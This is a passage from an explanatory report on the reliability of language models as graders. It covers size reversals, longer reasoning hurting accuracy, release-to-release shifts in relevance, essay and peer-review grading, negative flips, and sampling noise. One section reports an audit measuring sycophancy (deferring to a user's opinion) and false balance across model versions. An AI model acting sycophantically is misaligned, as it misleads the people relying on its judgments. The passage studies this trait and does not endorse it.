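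Saxena and colleagues counted a reversal when Net was at least 5 on a subtask with at least 20 questions. They found 375 reversals in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model led by at least 5 in 5,000 comparisons, or 47.9%. A Net of 5 equals 25 percentage points on a 20-question subtask but less than half a percentage point on one with 1,109 questions. Small samples can also produce reversals by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found 16 statistically significant reversals and 2,478 significant wins for the larger model.

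Reversals were rarest where the difference in size was greatest. In the three families with more than two models, the smallest model beat the largest by a Net of 5 or more in only 9 of 666 comparisons, or 1.4%:

| Family | Smallest and largest models | Reversals | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion and 235 billion | 4 | 222 |
| InternVL3.5 | 1 billion and 241 billion | 0 | 222 |
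| Gemma 3 | 4 billion and 27 billion | 5 | 222 |

We would expect this pattern from Takemoto's power law for moral dilemmas. Some reversals also depend on whether size means total parameters or parameters used per token. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that lost at jigsaws is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model that beat it. When the researchers kept only pairs in which the larger model used at least twice as many parameters per token, 239 reversals remained, or 2.9% of comparisons.

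Some reversals appear in too many model families to dismiss as quirks of one product. On thirteen subtasks, they appeared in at least three of the four families. On one of these, which includes questions about whether a camera moved left or right between two pictures, they appeared in all four.

Even when a reversal holds up, the smaller model may not have more skill. Saxena and colleagues reran six of their strongest cases. On the camera subtask, which had two options, the 2-billion and 8-billion Qwen models both scored 51.9%, no better than guessing. The 32-billion model scored 24.1% because it usually chose the wrong direction. Similarly, a small InternVL model scored 23.5% at picking the real photograph out of four images, where guessing would score 25%, and a larger one scored 2.3%. As in hindsight neglect, the larger models were consistently wrong while the smaller ones were roughly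 guessing. But in the three jigsaw cases, the smaller models scored about 80%, so they clearly could do the task.

Three of the researchers also checked 127 of the questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. They judged by majority vote that 84.3% were real mistakes by the larger model. In the other 15.7%, the official answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous. The share of such flawed questions could be higher in judgment tasks, where the correct answer is more often disputable.

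### What carries over to text

Saxena and colleagues also prompted both models in all 375 cases to reason step by step, and the median Net fell from +8 to 0. The smaller model still led by at least 5 in 96 cases, while the larger model now led by at least 5 in 101. The larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had previously lost. But the gap also closed partly because step-by-step reasoning lowered the smaller model's accuracy in 251 cases.

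The reversals that remained after reasoning mostly involved visual perception. Over 40% persisted on two benchmarks that rely heavily on it, compared with 7.6% on a large test of university-level knowledge. The most persistent reversals in this study are therefore the least relevant to grading essays or search results, since a text-only judge doesn't have to do things like work out which way a camera moved. Reversals that depended on knowledge are more relevant, and reasoning removed most of them.

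Larger models also do worse on some text problems. The 2026 paper *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* reports 115 benchmark problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66.1% and larger ones 41.5%. But these problems, like the image questions, have answer keys, so neither count shows how often a larger model would be worse at matching human grades on a scale from 0 to 3.

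The method carries over best. An evaluator choosing between two judges can give both the same passages, then count those that only the smaller judge grades correctly and those that only the larger one does. These counts can reveal a weakness on one kind of passage that an overall average would hide.

### When longer reasoning hurts

Step-by-step reasoning often helps larger models, but longer reasoning can make them less accurate. Gema and colleagues varied how long models reasoned and looked for tasks on which this happened. In the simplest task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant mathematics, and has to say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning got longer and it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers.

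In another test, which was closer to a judgment task, models predicted students' grades on a scale from 0 to 10, using facts such as their study hours, sleep and stress levels. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its errors grew, and it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress, which are plausible but weaker predictors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but several other models showed no clear trend.

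In some experiments, Gema and colleagues let the models decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. The longer answers may have been less accurate because a model writes more when it is already confused, not because longer reasoning causes mistakes. On logic puzzles, o3-mini's longer answers were less accurate when it chose the length itself, but its accuracy improved when the researchers gave it a larger reasoning budget. Claude Opus 4's results on the fruit question are stronger evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because its accuracy fell in both kinds of experiment.

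The harm may also depend on training. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound improved with longer reasoning, up to a point, after its developers rewarded the quality of its reasoning as well as its final answer. Without that training, longer reasoning either brought no clear benefit or made performance collapse.

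A simpler remedy for grade prediction was to include 8 or 16 other students and their real grades in the prompt. Every model then made smaller errors, and longer reasoning stopped hurting almost all of them. The researchers had picked those students at random, so hours of study predicted grades in the examples much as they did in the test. In contrast, the ten example bets in the hindsight neglect task misled models because they left out every good bet that lost and every bad bet that won.

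## Whether a newer release is a better judge

The most detailed comparison of successive releases looked at the grading of search results. Yu and colleagues kept the grading prompts fixed, changed only the model, and found that newer releases agreed better with human graders in some product lines and worse in others. Tests on essays, conference papers and research proposals also gave mixed results, although newer models have some advantages.

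### Grading search results

Yu and colleagues used passages from two years of TREC. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) defines the four grades. A 3 means the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A 2 means it has some answer, which may be unclear or hidden. A 1 means it seems related to the query but doesn't answer it, and a 0 means it has nothing to do with the query. Assessors graded 9,260 passages for 2019 and 11,386 for 2020, according to *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021).

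The models graded these passages with two prompts. With UMBRELA, the model reads an explanation of the grades, follows a few steps and gives a grade directly. With EXAM, the rubric is a set of exam questions that a model writes beforehand for each query. The judge rates from 0 to 5 how well the passage answers each question, and these ratings determine the passage's grade. The oldest model in each product line wrote the questions and all its successors used the same ones, so any change in the results had to come from the grading.

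The 23 models belonged to six lines: Google's Gemini Flash and Flash Lite, OpenAI's GPT Mini and Nano, and Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives exact match on the 2019 passages for some of these lines, from oldest release to newest.

| Line and releases | Prompt | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5, 3.1, 3.5 | UMBRELA | 45.12, 46.80, 54.10 |
| Llama 2, 3, 3.1 | UMBRELA | 21.97, 22.95, 35.93 |
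| Gemini Flash 2.5, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | UMBRELA | 42.70, 47.61, 48.28, 45.01, 46.65 |
| GPT Mini 4o, 4.1, 5, 5.4 | UMBRELA | 55.80, 45.79, 35.63, 35.13 |
| GPT Mini 4o, 4.1, 5, 5.4 | EXAM | 38.95, 37.16, 45.06, 44.52 |
| Qwen 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 | UMBRELA | 26.92, 45.85, 58.12, 42.76, 36.09 |
| Qwen 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 | EXAM | 39.90, 39.81, 47.87, 15.15, 56.43 |

Flash Lite and Llama improved with every release. Gemini Flash peaked with version 3.6 and then declined. Qwen peaked with Qwen2.5 under UMBRELA, but under EXAM it fell sharply with Qwen3 and then reached its highest score with Qwen3.5. These differences are too large to be random variation between runs. When Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times on the 2019 passages, exact match varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

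Exact match under UMBRELA fell with each newer release, on both the 2019 and 2020 passages. It appears to rise before it falls in Yu and colleagues' table because the table lists GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, before GPT-4o Mini, which it released in July 2024.

The prompt mattered as much as the model. Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered exact match by 20 points under UMBRELA and raised it by 6 under EXAM. GPT-4o Mini may suit UMBRELA unusually well, since the prompt was originally evaluated with GPT-4o. But *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) found that DeepSeek V3, from a different developer, did about as well as GPT-4o with the same prompt. Llama-3.3-70B did slightly worse, and smaller models did worse still.

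Across all six lines, both prompts and both years, exact match rose in 42 of the 68 steps from one release to the next and fell in 26. The newest model in a line beat the oldest in 21 of 24 comparisons. As with size, a large jump is more likely to improve the score than a single step. A user who replaces a model from several releases ago will probably get more exact matches, but one who installs every update can expect some to lower the score.

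### Why exact match can mislead

Exact match is an awkward measure here because most of the passages are irrelevant. In TREC's published labels, 5,158 of the 9,260 passages from 2019 have grade 0. A judge that gave every passage a 0 would score 55.7%, and only three of the 46 results on those passages are higher. On the 2020 passages it would score 68.3%, and only one result is higher.

So a newer model can raise its exact match just by giving more zeros. This may explain why Flash Lite's exact match under EXAM on the 2019 passages rose from 44.57% to 52.66% while its correlation with the human grades fell from 0.321 to 0.233. It may also explain much of Qwen's recovery. Qwen3.5-9B scored almost 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B under EXAM, but their correlations were practically the same, at 0.371 and 0.369.

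Exact match can also exaggerate a decline. GPT-5 Mini lost 20 points under UMBRELA, but its correlation with the human grades was 0.557, not far below GPT-4o Mini's 0.609. A shifted decision threshold, like Judge A's in the earlier worked example, would have this effect. A dispute over whether ChatGPT had got worse in 2023 was also about whether the model had lost a capability or only changed its behavior.

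Correlation shows somewhat more progress under UMBRELA. In both years, the newest release had a higher correlation than the oldest in every line except GPT Mini. But most of that progress came early. All five Gemini Flash models had correlations between 0.58 and 0.60 on the 2019 passages, so the four updates changed the models' grades far more than how well they ranked the passages.

### Negative flips

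A negative flip is an item that the older model got right and the newer one gets wrong. Two releases can have the same average score and still disagree about many items. Suppose an old model grades passages 1 to 50 of 100 correctly and its successor grades passages 26 to 75 correctly. Both score 50%, but the update introduces 25 negative flips and corrects 25 earlier errors.

Yu and colleagues pooled the two years and counted the flips for each pair of releases. Under UMBRELA, the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a flip rate of 6.7%, and going back from 3.1 to 3 had a rate of 21.8%. They describe such rates as shares of the correct grades that a user loses by switching, but their own results imply that the rates are shares of all passages. For any update,

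change in exact match = share newly right − share newly wrong

Across all 20,646 passages, Llama 3 matched the human grade on 23.4% and Llama 3.1 on 38.6%, a gain of 15.2 points. The two flip rates appear to be shares of all passages, because their difference, 21.8 − 6.7 = 15.1 points, matches that gain apart from rounding. If they were shares of each model's correct grades, the gain would be 0.218 × 38.6 − 0.067 × 23.4, or 6.8 points.

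To find the share of the older model's correct grades that an update lost, we divide the published rate by that model's exact match. For Llama, this is 6.7 / 23.4, or 29%. For the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini under UMBRELA, it is 28.0 / 58.3, or 48%. The table gives this share for some other updates.

| Update | Prompt | Older model right | Newly wrong | Newly right | Share of earlier correct grades lost |
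|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | UMBRELA | 48.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | UMBRELA | 53.4% | 5.7% | 10.7% | 11% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | UMBRELA | 23.4% | 6.7% | 21.8% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | UMBRELA | 58.9% | 22.6% | 9.8% | 38% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | 58.3% | 28.0% | 7.1% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | EXAM | 45.3% | 11.5% | 14.8% | 25% |

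Even an update that improves grading overall introduces some new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was clearly better than 3.1 on average, but it misgraded about one in nine of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly. Anyone who relies on particular grades, for instance in a test collection or a published ranking, would have to check them again.

Not every flip is a loss of skill. Llama 3 matched the human grade on 23.4% of passages, and picking one of the four grades at random would match on 25%. Many of Llama 3's correct grades were probably luck, so no successor could be expected to repeat them.

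Yu and colleagues also warn against going back to an older, cheaper model, because reversing a successful update loses more correct grades than the update did. This follows from the averages, since going back from a model with higher exact match must lose more correct grades than it regains. When the older model has the higher exact match, going back is the better choice. For example, returning from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-4o Mini with the UMBRELA prompt would lose correct grades on 7% of passages and regain them on 28%.

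Compared with UMBRELA, the EXAM rubric reduced the loss of correct grades in some model updates and increased it in others. It cut the share lost between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini from 48% to 25%, but raised the share lost between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash from 11% to 23%. Yu and colleagues suggest that explicit questions keep grades more stable when a model's behavior has changed a lot, while a long chain of steps gives a small change more places to alter the result. They support the second explanation with the many flips under EXAM in which the newer model's score contradicted its own reasoning, but they did not test the first.

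### What went wrong in the flipped grades

To find out why correct grades became wrong, Yu and colleagues looked at the reasoning the Gemini Flash models wrote before each grade. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the query, the passage, the human grade and both models' reasoning, and asked it to name the newer model's main mistake. It classified 4,933 flips under UMBRELA and 6,854 under EXAM, all from the 2019 passages. The table shows the most common categories.

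| Newer model's mistake | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| Gave one detail too much weight | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| Applied the criteria too rigidly | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| Matched keywords instead of meaning | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| Gave a slightly relevant passage a 0 | 0.8% | 33.3% |
| Gave a score that contradicted its own reasoning | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Gave too much credit for a passing mention | 2.3% | 14.2% |

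In the first category, for example, a passage answers the query but contains one unrelated topic, and the newer model treats that topic as decisive. The contradictory scores under EXAM are a different problem, because the model interpreted the passage correctly but still produced the wrong score. A developer could look for such contradictions without human grades.

The largest EXAM category fits the suspicion that newer Gemini models give more zeros. A stricter model will turn some correct 1s into 0s, which count as flips, but it will also correct some of the older model's overly generous grades, which the flips don't include. Gemini Flash's exact match under EXAM rose from 44.81% to 52.31% between 2.5 and 3.8 on the same 2019 passages.

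The percentages are rough. People checked only 50 of the 11,787 classifications, and Yu and colleagues report that these were consistent with human interpretation but give no rate of agreement. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also one of the models under examination. Because the prompt told it that the newer model had failed, it had to find a mistake even where the human grade was debatable. Nobody checked what the older models had done wrong on passages that the newer ones got right, so we can't tell whether any of these mistakes became more common.

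### Essays, conference papers and proposals

Essay grading shows the same split between ranking and agreement. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of an older and a newer version. Weighted kappa, in the table, measures agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no greater than chance.

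| Update | Average score relative to people | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 to −40 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

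Agreement rose in two of the five updates, fell in two and showed no clear change in one. Correlation did not fall in any of them. Agreement improved when the newer model's average score moved closer to the human average and worsened when it moved away. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the average essay score fell by 133 points, although the newer model ranked the essays at least as well. A school that upgraded mid-year could have mistaken this drop for a sharp decline in its students' writing.

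The human scores in this study come from websites that correct practice essays, and each essay has only one published score, so the correlations of around 0.5 may understate how well the models grade. Sunkavalli accessed all 12 models through one hosting platform, so a change in the platform's software could have contributed to the shifts.

The shifts in peer review are larger. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked 20 recent models to review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference had made its decisions. Each model gave a rating from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 count as favouring acceptance. On a sample of 24 papers, less a few exclusions, the share rated 3 or 4 by successive versions of Claude Opus was:

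| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 46% | 54% | 17% | 12% | 31% |

All five versions came out between February and September 2026. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5. On 60 other submissions, it fell by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. OpenAI's models were strict in every generation and changed much less.

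Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions did not make the two Opus versions agree. Opus 5.5 still favoured 12% of the papers, while Opus 4.6 went up to 92%. The difference lies partly in the text of their reviews, where Opus 5.5 lists more weaknesses. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had both versions rate the remaining criticism. The acceptance rate averaged 35 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5's reviews than with Opus 4.6's, though the size of the gap depended on which version did the rating. The gap was also 35 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did the rating.

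Opus 4.6 and 5.5 ranked the papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 submissions, though two runs of the same version agreed more closely. On 99 submissions, Opus 5.5's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third reviewer's ratings, though the margin of error on the difference just includes zero. A conference could therefore use Opus 5.5 to rank papers, but a cut-off chosen for Opus 4.6 would reject almost everything if applied to Opus 5.5's scores. Guo will also be able to test the rankings against ICLR's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

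Newer judges aren't always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examined three updates of open models as judges of research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on specially chosen proposals, but the difference was small and uncertain on a broader set.

The third update, Mistral Small 3.2, gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, and its top 30% differed from its predecessor's by 59%. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects instead of giving a score, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores. It did not have this problem on code reviews. An evaluator who looked only at the average score, or read a few of the comments, could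 have missed the failure.

The other two updates made the models better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. Zhang and Yang found that the gap between the average scores of the two groups grew from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations with the new Qwen model and from 1.00 to 3.92 with the new Gemma model. Users would still have had to adjust their cut-offs or grade the proposals again.

Sometimes an update makes no measurable difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases from the Chinese developer MiniMax at choosing the better of two answers, using three datasets of 419 to 1,997 answer pairs. The statistical test compared the number of items that only the older model got right with the number that only the newer one got right. None of the nine comparisons showed a significant change, and accuracy never moved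 by more than 2.2 points. The test could detect a large improvement, since the step from the 1.7-billion-parameter to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was significant on two of the datasets, but it could have missed a small one.

### Predicting which answers will flip

If users could tell in advance which items an update would get wrong, they could send those to the old model and everything else to the new one. Sheng and Lu (2026) tested this idea in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, using six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. These are exam tasks with answers a program can check, not judgment tasks.

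On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the newer model in each of the five main updates got wrong between 25% and 29% of the questions the older model had answered correctly, although overall accuracy fell in only one update, by 0.6 points. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, the share was 29%, the same as in the grading of search results. The models had to answer MMLU-Pro without reasoning, and the older ones got fewer than half of the questions right, so here too some of the correct answers lost in the updates were probably lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics on which Qwen2.5 already did very well, Qwen3 got wrong only 2.6% of the questions Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

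The simplest warning sign is the new model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Other signs compare the two models, such as how much less probability the new model gives to the old model's answer. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen item that did not flip. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

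Among the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85. But a user without an answer key doesn't know which questions those are, and across all questions the score dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. The new model is likely to be wrong on questions where its confidence is low, but the old model got many of the same questions wrong too, so switching back would not help.

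Comparisons between the two models were more useful for programming and harder mathematics, where a model can write a fluent, confident answer that contains a mistake. But no single sign was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely did better than using the best one alone.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of items back to the old model. They give three examples:

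| Update and task | Warning sign | Flips repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, school mathematics | Comparison of the two models | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | Comparison of the two models | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | Comparison of the two models | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

In the first example, confidence would have caught more flips, at 40.0%. Sending items back to the old model can lower accuracy because it gets some wrong that the new model had right. Even the gain in the third example is only three problems out of 164, and Sheng and Lu chose the warning sign after seeing the results.

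This would be harder still with an LLM judge. Checking for the warning signs requires access to a model's probabilities or internal workings, which many commercial services don't provide. The user must also keep the old model available, which is not always possible. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay study. When the judge grades on a scale, a flip may only mean that the new model has moved its threshold. If it now grades everything one point lower, adding a point would repair more grades than sending a tenth of them to the old model.

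### Where newer models do better

*Rating Roulette* (2025) compared three LLM judges with human labels on datasets about summaries and concluded that newer and larger models usually perform better, although the results varied greatly between datasets. The comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from being newer, because it included only three judges and they differed in size as well as age.

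A broader audit found a clear difference between major versions and smaller updates. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) tested 18 models from six developers for traits such as sycophancy (the tendency to defer to a user's opinion) and false balance (treating two sides as equally credible when the evidence favours one). Each item was a short passage with a blank and five possible ways to fill it, each scored from 1 to 5 on a fixed rubric. Lower scores are better for undesirable traits.

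| Major version change | Comparisons in which the newer model scored lower |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Grok 3 Mini to Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

The newer model did better in 26 of 30 comparisons. Smaller updates showed no such pattern. For instance, GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5 on 4 of 8 traits, as we would expect from chance. Bosnjakovic suggests that developers have changed their post-training methods, but did not test this.

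The result is good news for users of LLM judges, since a judge that defers less to authority should be harder to sway with a confident but wrong answer. But the 26 successes are weaker evidence than they look. Several of the traits are varieties of sycophancy, so a single change in training could improve many scores at once. Language models wrote the items and checked their quality, and Bosnjakovic had not established that the scores predict how a model behaves elsewhere. The audit also didn't compare the models' grades with human ones.

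In relevance grading, whether a new version is major or minor doesn't predict whether it will judge better. GPT-5 Mini, a major new version, did 10 points worse than GPT-4.1 Mini under UMBRELA on the 2019 passages, while Llama 3.1, a minor one, did 13 points better than Llama 3.

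## Sampling noise and failed outputs in small evaluations

Some reversals rest on a few dozen items or fewer, so they may be due to chance. When two models are close, the better one will often score lower by luck, and a researcher who compares enough models will find some that seem to be out of order. Some small models also give the same answer to nearly everything, and others produce output that a scoring program can't read, so their scores may be a poor measure of their judgment.

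### How far luck moves a score

The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on a sample of items and its true accuracy over all items of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for items scored right or wrong, where p is the accuracy and n the number of items:

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Suppose two judges have true accuracies of 70% and 72%. On 150 items, each score has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. If the judges grade different items, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(3.7² + 3.7²), or 5.2 points. The true gap is only 2 points, so the weaker judge scores higher about 35% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

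Giving both judges the same items removes some of the luck, because neither can draw an easier set. Only the items that exactly one judge gets right now affect the gap. If d is the share of such items and g is the true gap, then

SE of the gap = √[(d − g²) / n]

Suppose only the better judge is right on 11% of the items and only the weaker judge is right on 9%, so exactly one judge is right on 20%. With 150 items, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √[(0.20 − 0.02²) / 150], or 3.6 points, and the weaker judge still comes out ahead about 29% of the time.

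The same quantities determine how many items an evaluator needs. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level of 0.05,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

which comes to about 3,900 items.

| | Different items | Same items |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap on 150 items | 5.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Chance that the weaker judge is ahead | 35% | 29% |
| Items needed to detect the gap | 8,100 per judge | 3,900 |

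Real evaluations give similar figures. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, using the same items for both models cut the number needed by a median factor of 2.15. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated that detecting a 55–45 split (the same split as 11% against 9%) takes 617 informative items, meaning items on which the two models get different verdicts. This assumes a test for a difference in only one direction. The benchmark they studied has 750 items, but between 39% and 55% of them were uninformative, so it would need over 1,000 items.

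Detecting a large gap takes far fewer items. If the judges still differ on 20% of items but the true gap is 10 points, about 150 shared items are enough.

These formulas assume a reasonably large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that they usually make the error bars too small with fewer than a few hundred items. For small right-or-wrong comparisons, an exact paired test avoids the problem. It ignores items that both models get right or both get wrong and treats each of the others as a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that fair tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

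### Many models, many chances

The scores of five equally good releases can fall in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, and only one of those orders rises at every step. The scores will therefore fail to rise steadily 119 times out of 120. A finding that scores "do not improve monotonically" is what we would expect if nothing had changed, and it is no evidence that any release got worse.

Testing every pair of models for significance also produces false differences, on average one in every 20 comparisons between equal models at the 0.05 level. Researchers can correct for this by raising the p-values to account for the number of tests. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), one difference between two models on 546 items had a p-value of 0.035 before correction and 0.104 after. A similar correction reduced Saxena and colleagues' reversals on image questions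 from 375 to 16.

A small evaluation that fails to confirm a reversal usually can't rule one out. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compared judging methods on 400 items, warns readers to treat a non-significant difference as "no evidence of effect", not as "no effect".

### Three Llama releases and 14 pairs of questionnaires

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, report a reversal that shows the limits of a small sample. For each of 40 real people, they gave a model the person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had it fill in a different questionnaire as that person. They then compared the correlation between scores on the two questionnaires across these 40 people with the real correlation among 2,058 people. Sign agreement is the share of questionnaire pairs for which the two correlations had the same sign.

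They compared three Llama releases, all with 70 billion parameters, on 14 pairs:

| Release | Sign agreement | Match with the human correlations (Pearson) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 13 of 14 (92.9%) | 0.679 | 0.383 |
| Llama 3.1 | 13 of 14 (92.9%) | 0.696 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 0.649 | 0.403 |

The drop from 92.9% to 71.4% is a difference of three pairs out of 14. The evidence for a real decline would be strongest if Llama 3.3 had got three pairs wrong that its predecessor got right, and none the other way round. Even then, p would be 0.25, the chance that three fair coins all land the same way (2 × (1/2)³). If Llama 3.3 lost four pairs and gained one, p would be 0.375. The correlations are no more conclusive. With 14 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.696 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.90.

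The choice of pairs also made a large difference. Qwen3.8's sign agreement fell from 82.7% on a fuller set of 139 pairs to 71.4% on these 14, while Llama 3.1's rose from 86.3% to 92.9%. Lee and Wang took two pairs from each of seven groups, so the 14 were not a simple random sample, but the shifts are still about as large as the differences they were trying to measure.

Lee and Wang call the exact ranking "indicative only", yet they treat the lack of steady improvement as a finding. If the three models were equally good, their scores would still fail to rise steadily five times out of six by chance. Lee and Wang's advice to test each release before relying on it is sound, but these results give little reason to think that Llama 3.3 is worse.

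### Forty mistakes in a manuscript

A larger study of journal editing has the same weakness. Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, tested open models on a workstation that a small editorial office could buy. In the main task, each model had to find 40 violations of a journal's guidelines in a specially written manuscript. A Qwen3.5 model that takes up 81 GB of storage found 36, and a 17 GB Qwen3.8 model found 33. In the gpt-oss family, the 65 GB model found 16 and the 13 GB model found 19.

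Both gaps are three violations, so the smallest possible p-value is again 0.25. Neither the larger model's lead in the first comparison nor its deficit in the second is statistically significant. The first comparison also mixes size with version, because the smaller model is newer. Ozaki reports no significance test for either comparison.

In all eight tasks, the rank correlation between storage size and score was between −0.19 and 0.13, but each task included at most 17 models. With 17 models, an observed correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. Ozaki acknowledges that the study found no detectable association, which doesn't show that there is none.

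Ozaki also used each model's best result from several prompts and settings, but tried some models in more ways than others, which gave those models more chances to score high by luck. Among the seven models that gave usable output with each of two prompts, switching prompts changed the number of violations found by −2 to +11.

The test also requires little judgment. By counting words and matching patterns, a 220-line program with no language model found 31 of the violations in under a tenth of a second. Ozaki classified only four of the 40 as requiring a model or person to interpret what a statement means, which is too few to rank 17 models.

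### Rerunning a model and resampling the items

Ozaki repeated 15 of the test conditions with different random seeds. Twelve gave the same score all three times, and the other three varied by one violation. The 81 GB model found 36 violations every time, and the 17 GB model found 33. This shows only that the scores are repeatable on this manuscript. Another manuscript would contain different violations, and the models could rank differently on it.

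*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from which questions happened to be drawn. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both always give the same answers. There is no prediction noise, so rerunning the test would produce the same scores, but a new set of 100 questions could easily put the first model ahead.

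*New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A user who wants to know which judge will do better on next month's essays needs to compare their accuracy on the wider range.

Averaging several runs still helps. Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger of the two on standard benchmarks. On a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over many runs reduced the smallest detectable gap between two models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Those benchmarks all have checkable answers, so the relative sizes of the two kinds of noise may differ for judgment tasks.

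Many evaluators instead set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Suppose a judge would grade one passage correctly 60% of the time and a second passage correctly 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it may always get the first right and the second wrong. Reruns now agree, but the score depends more on which passages are in the sample. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance that reruns can't remove.

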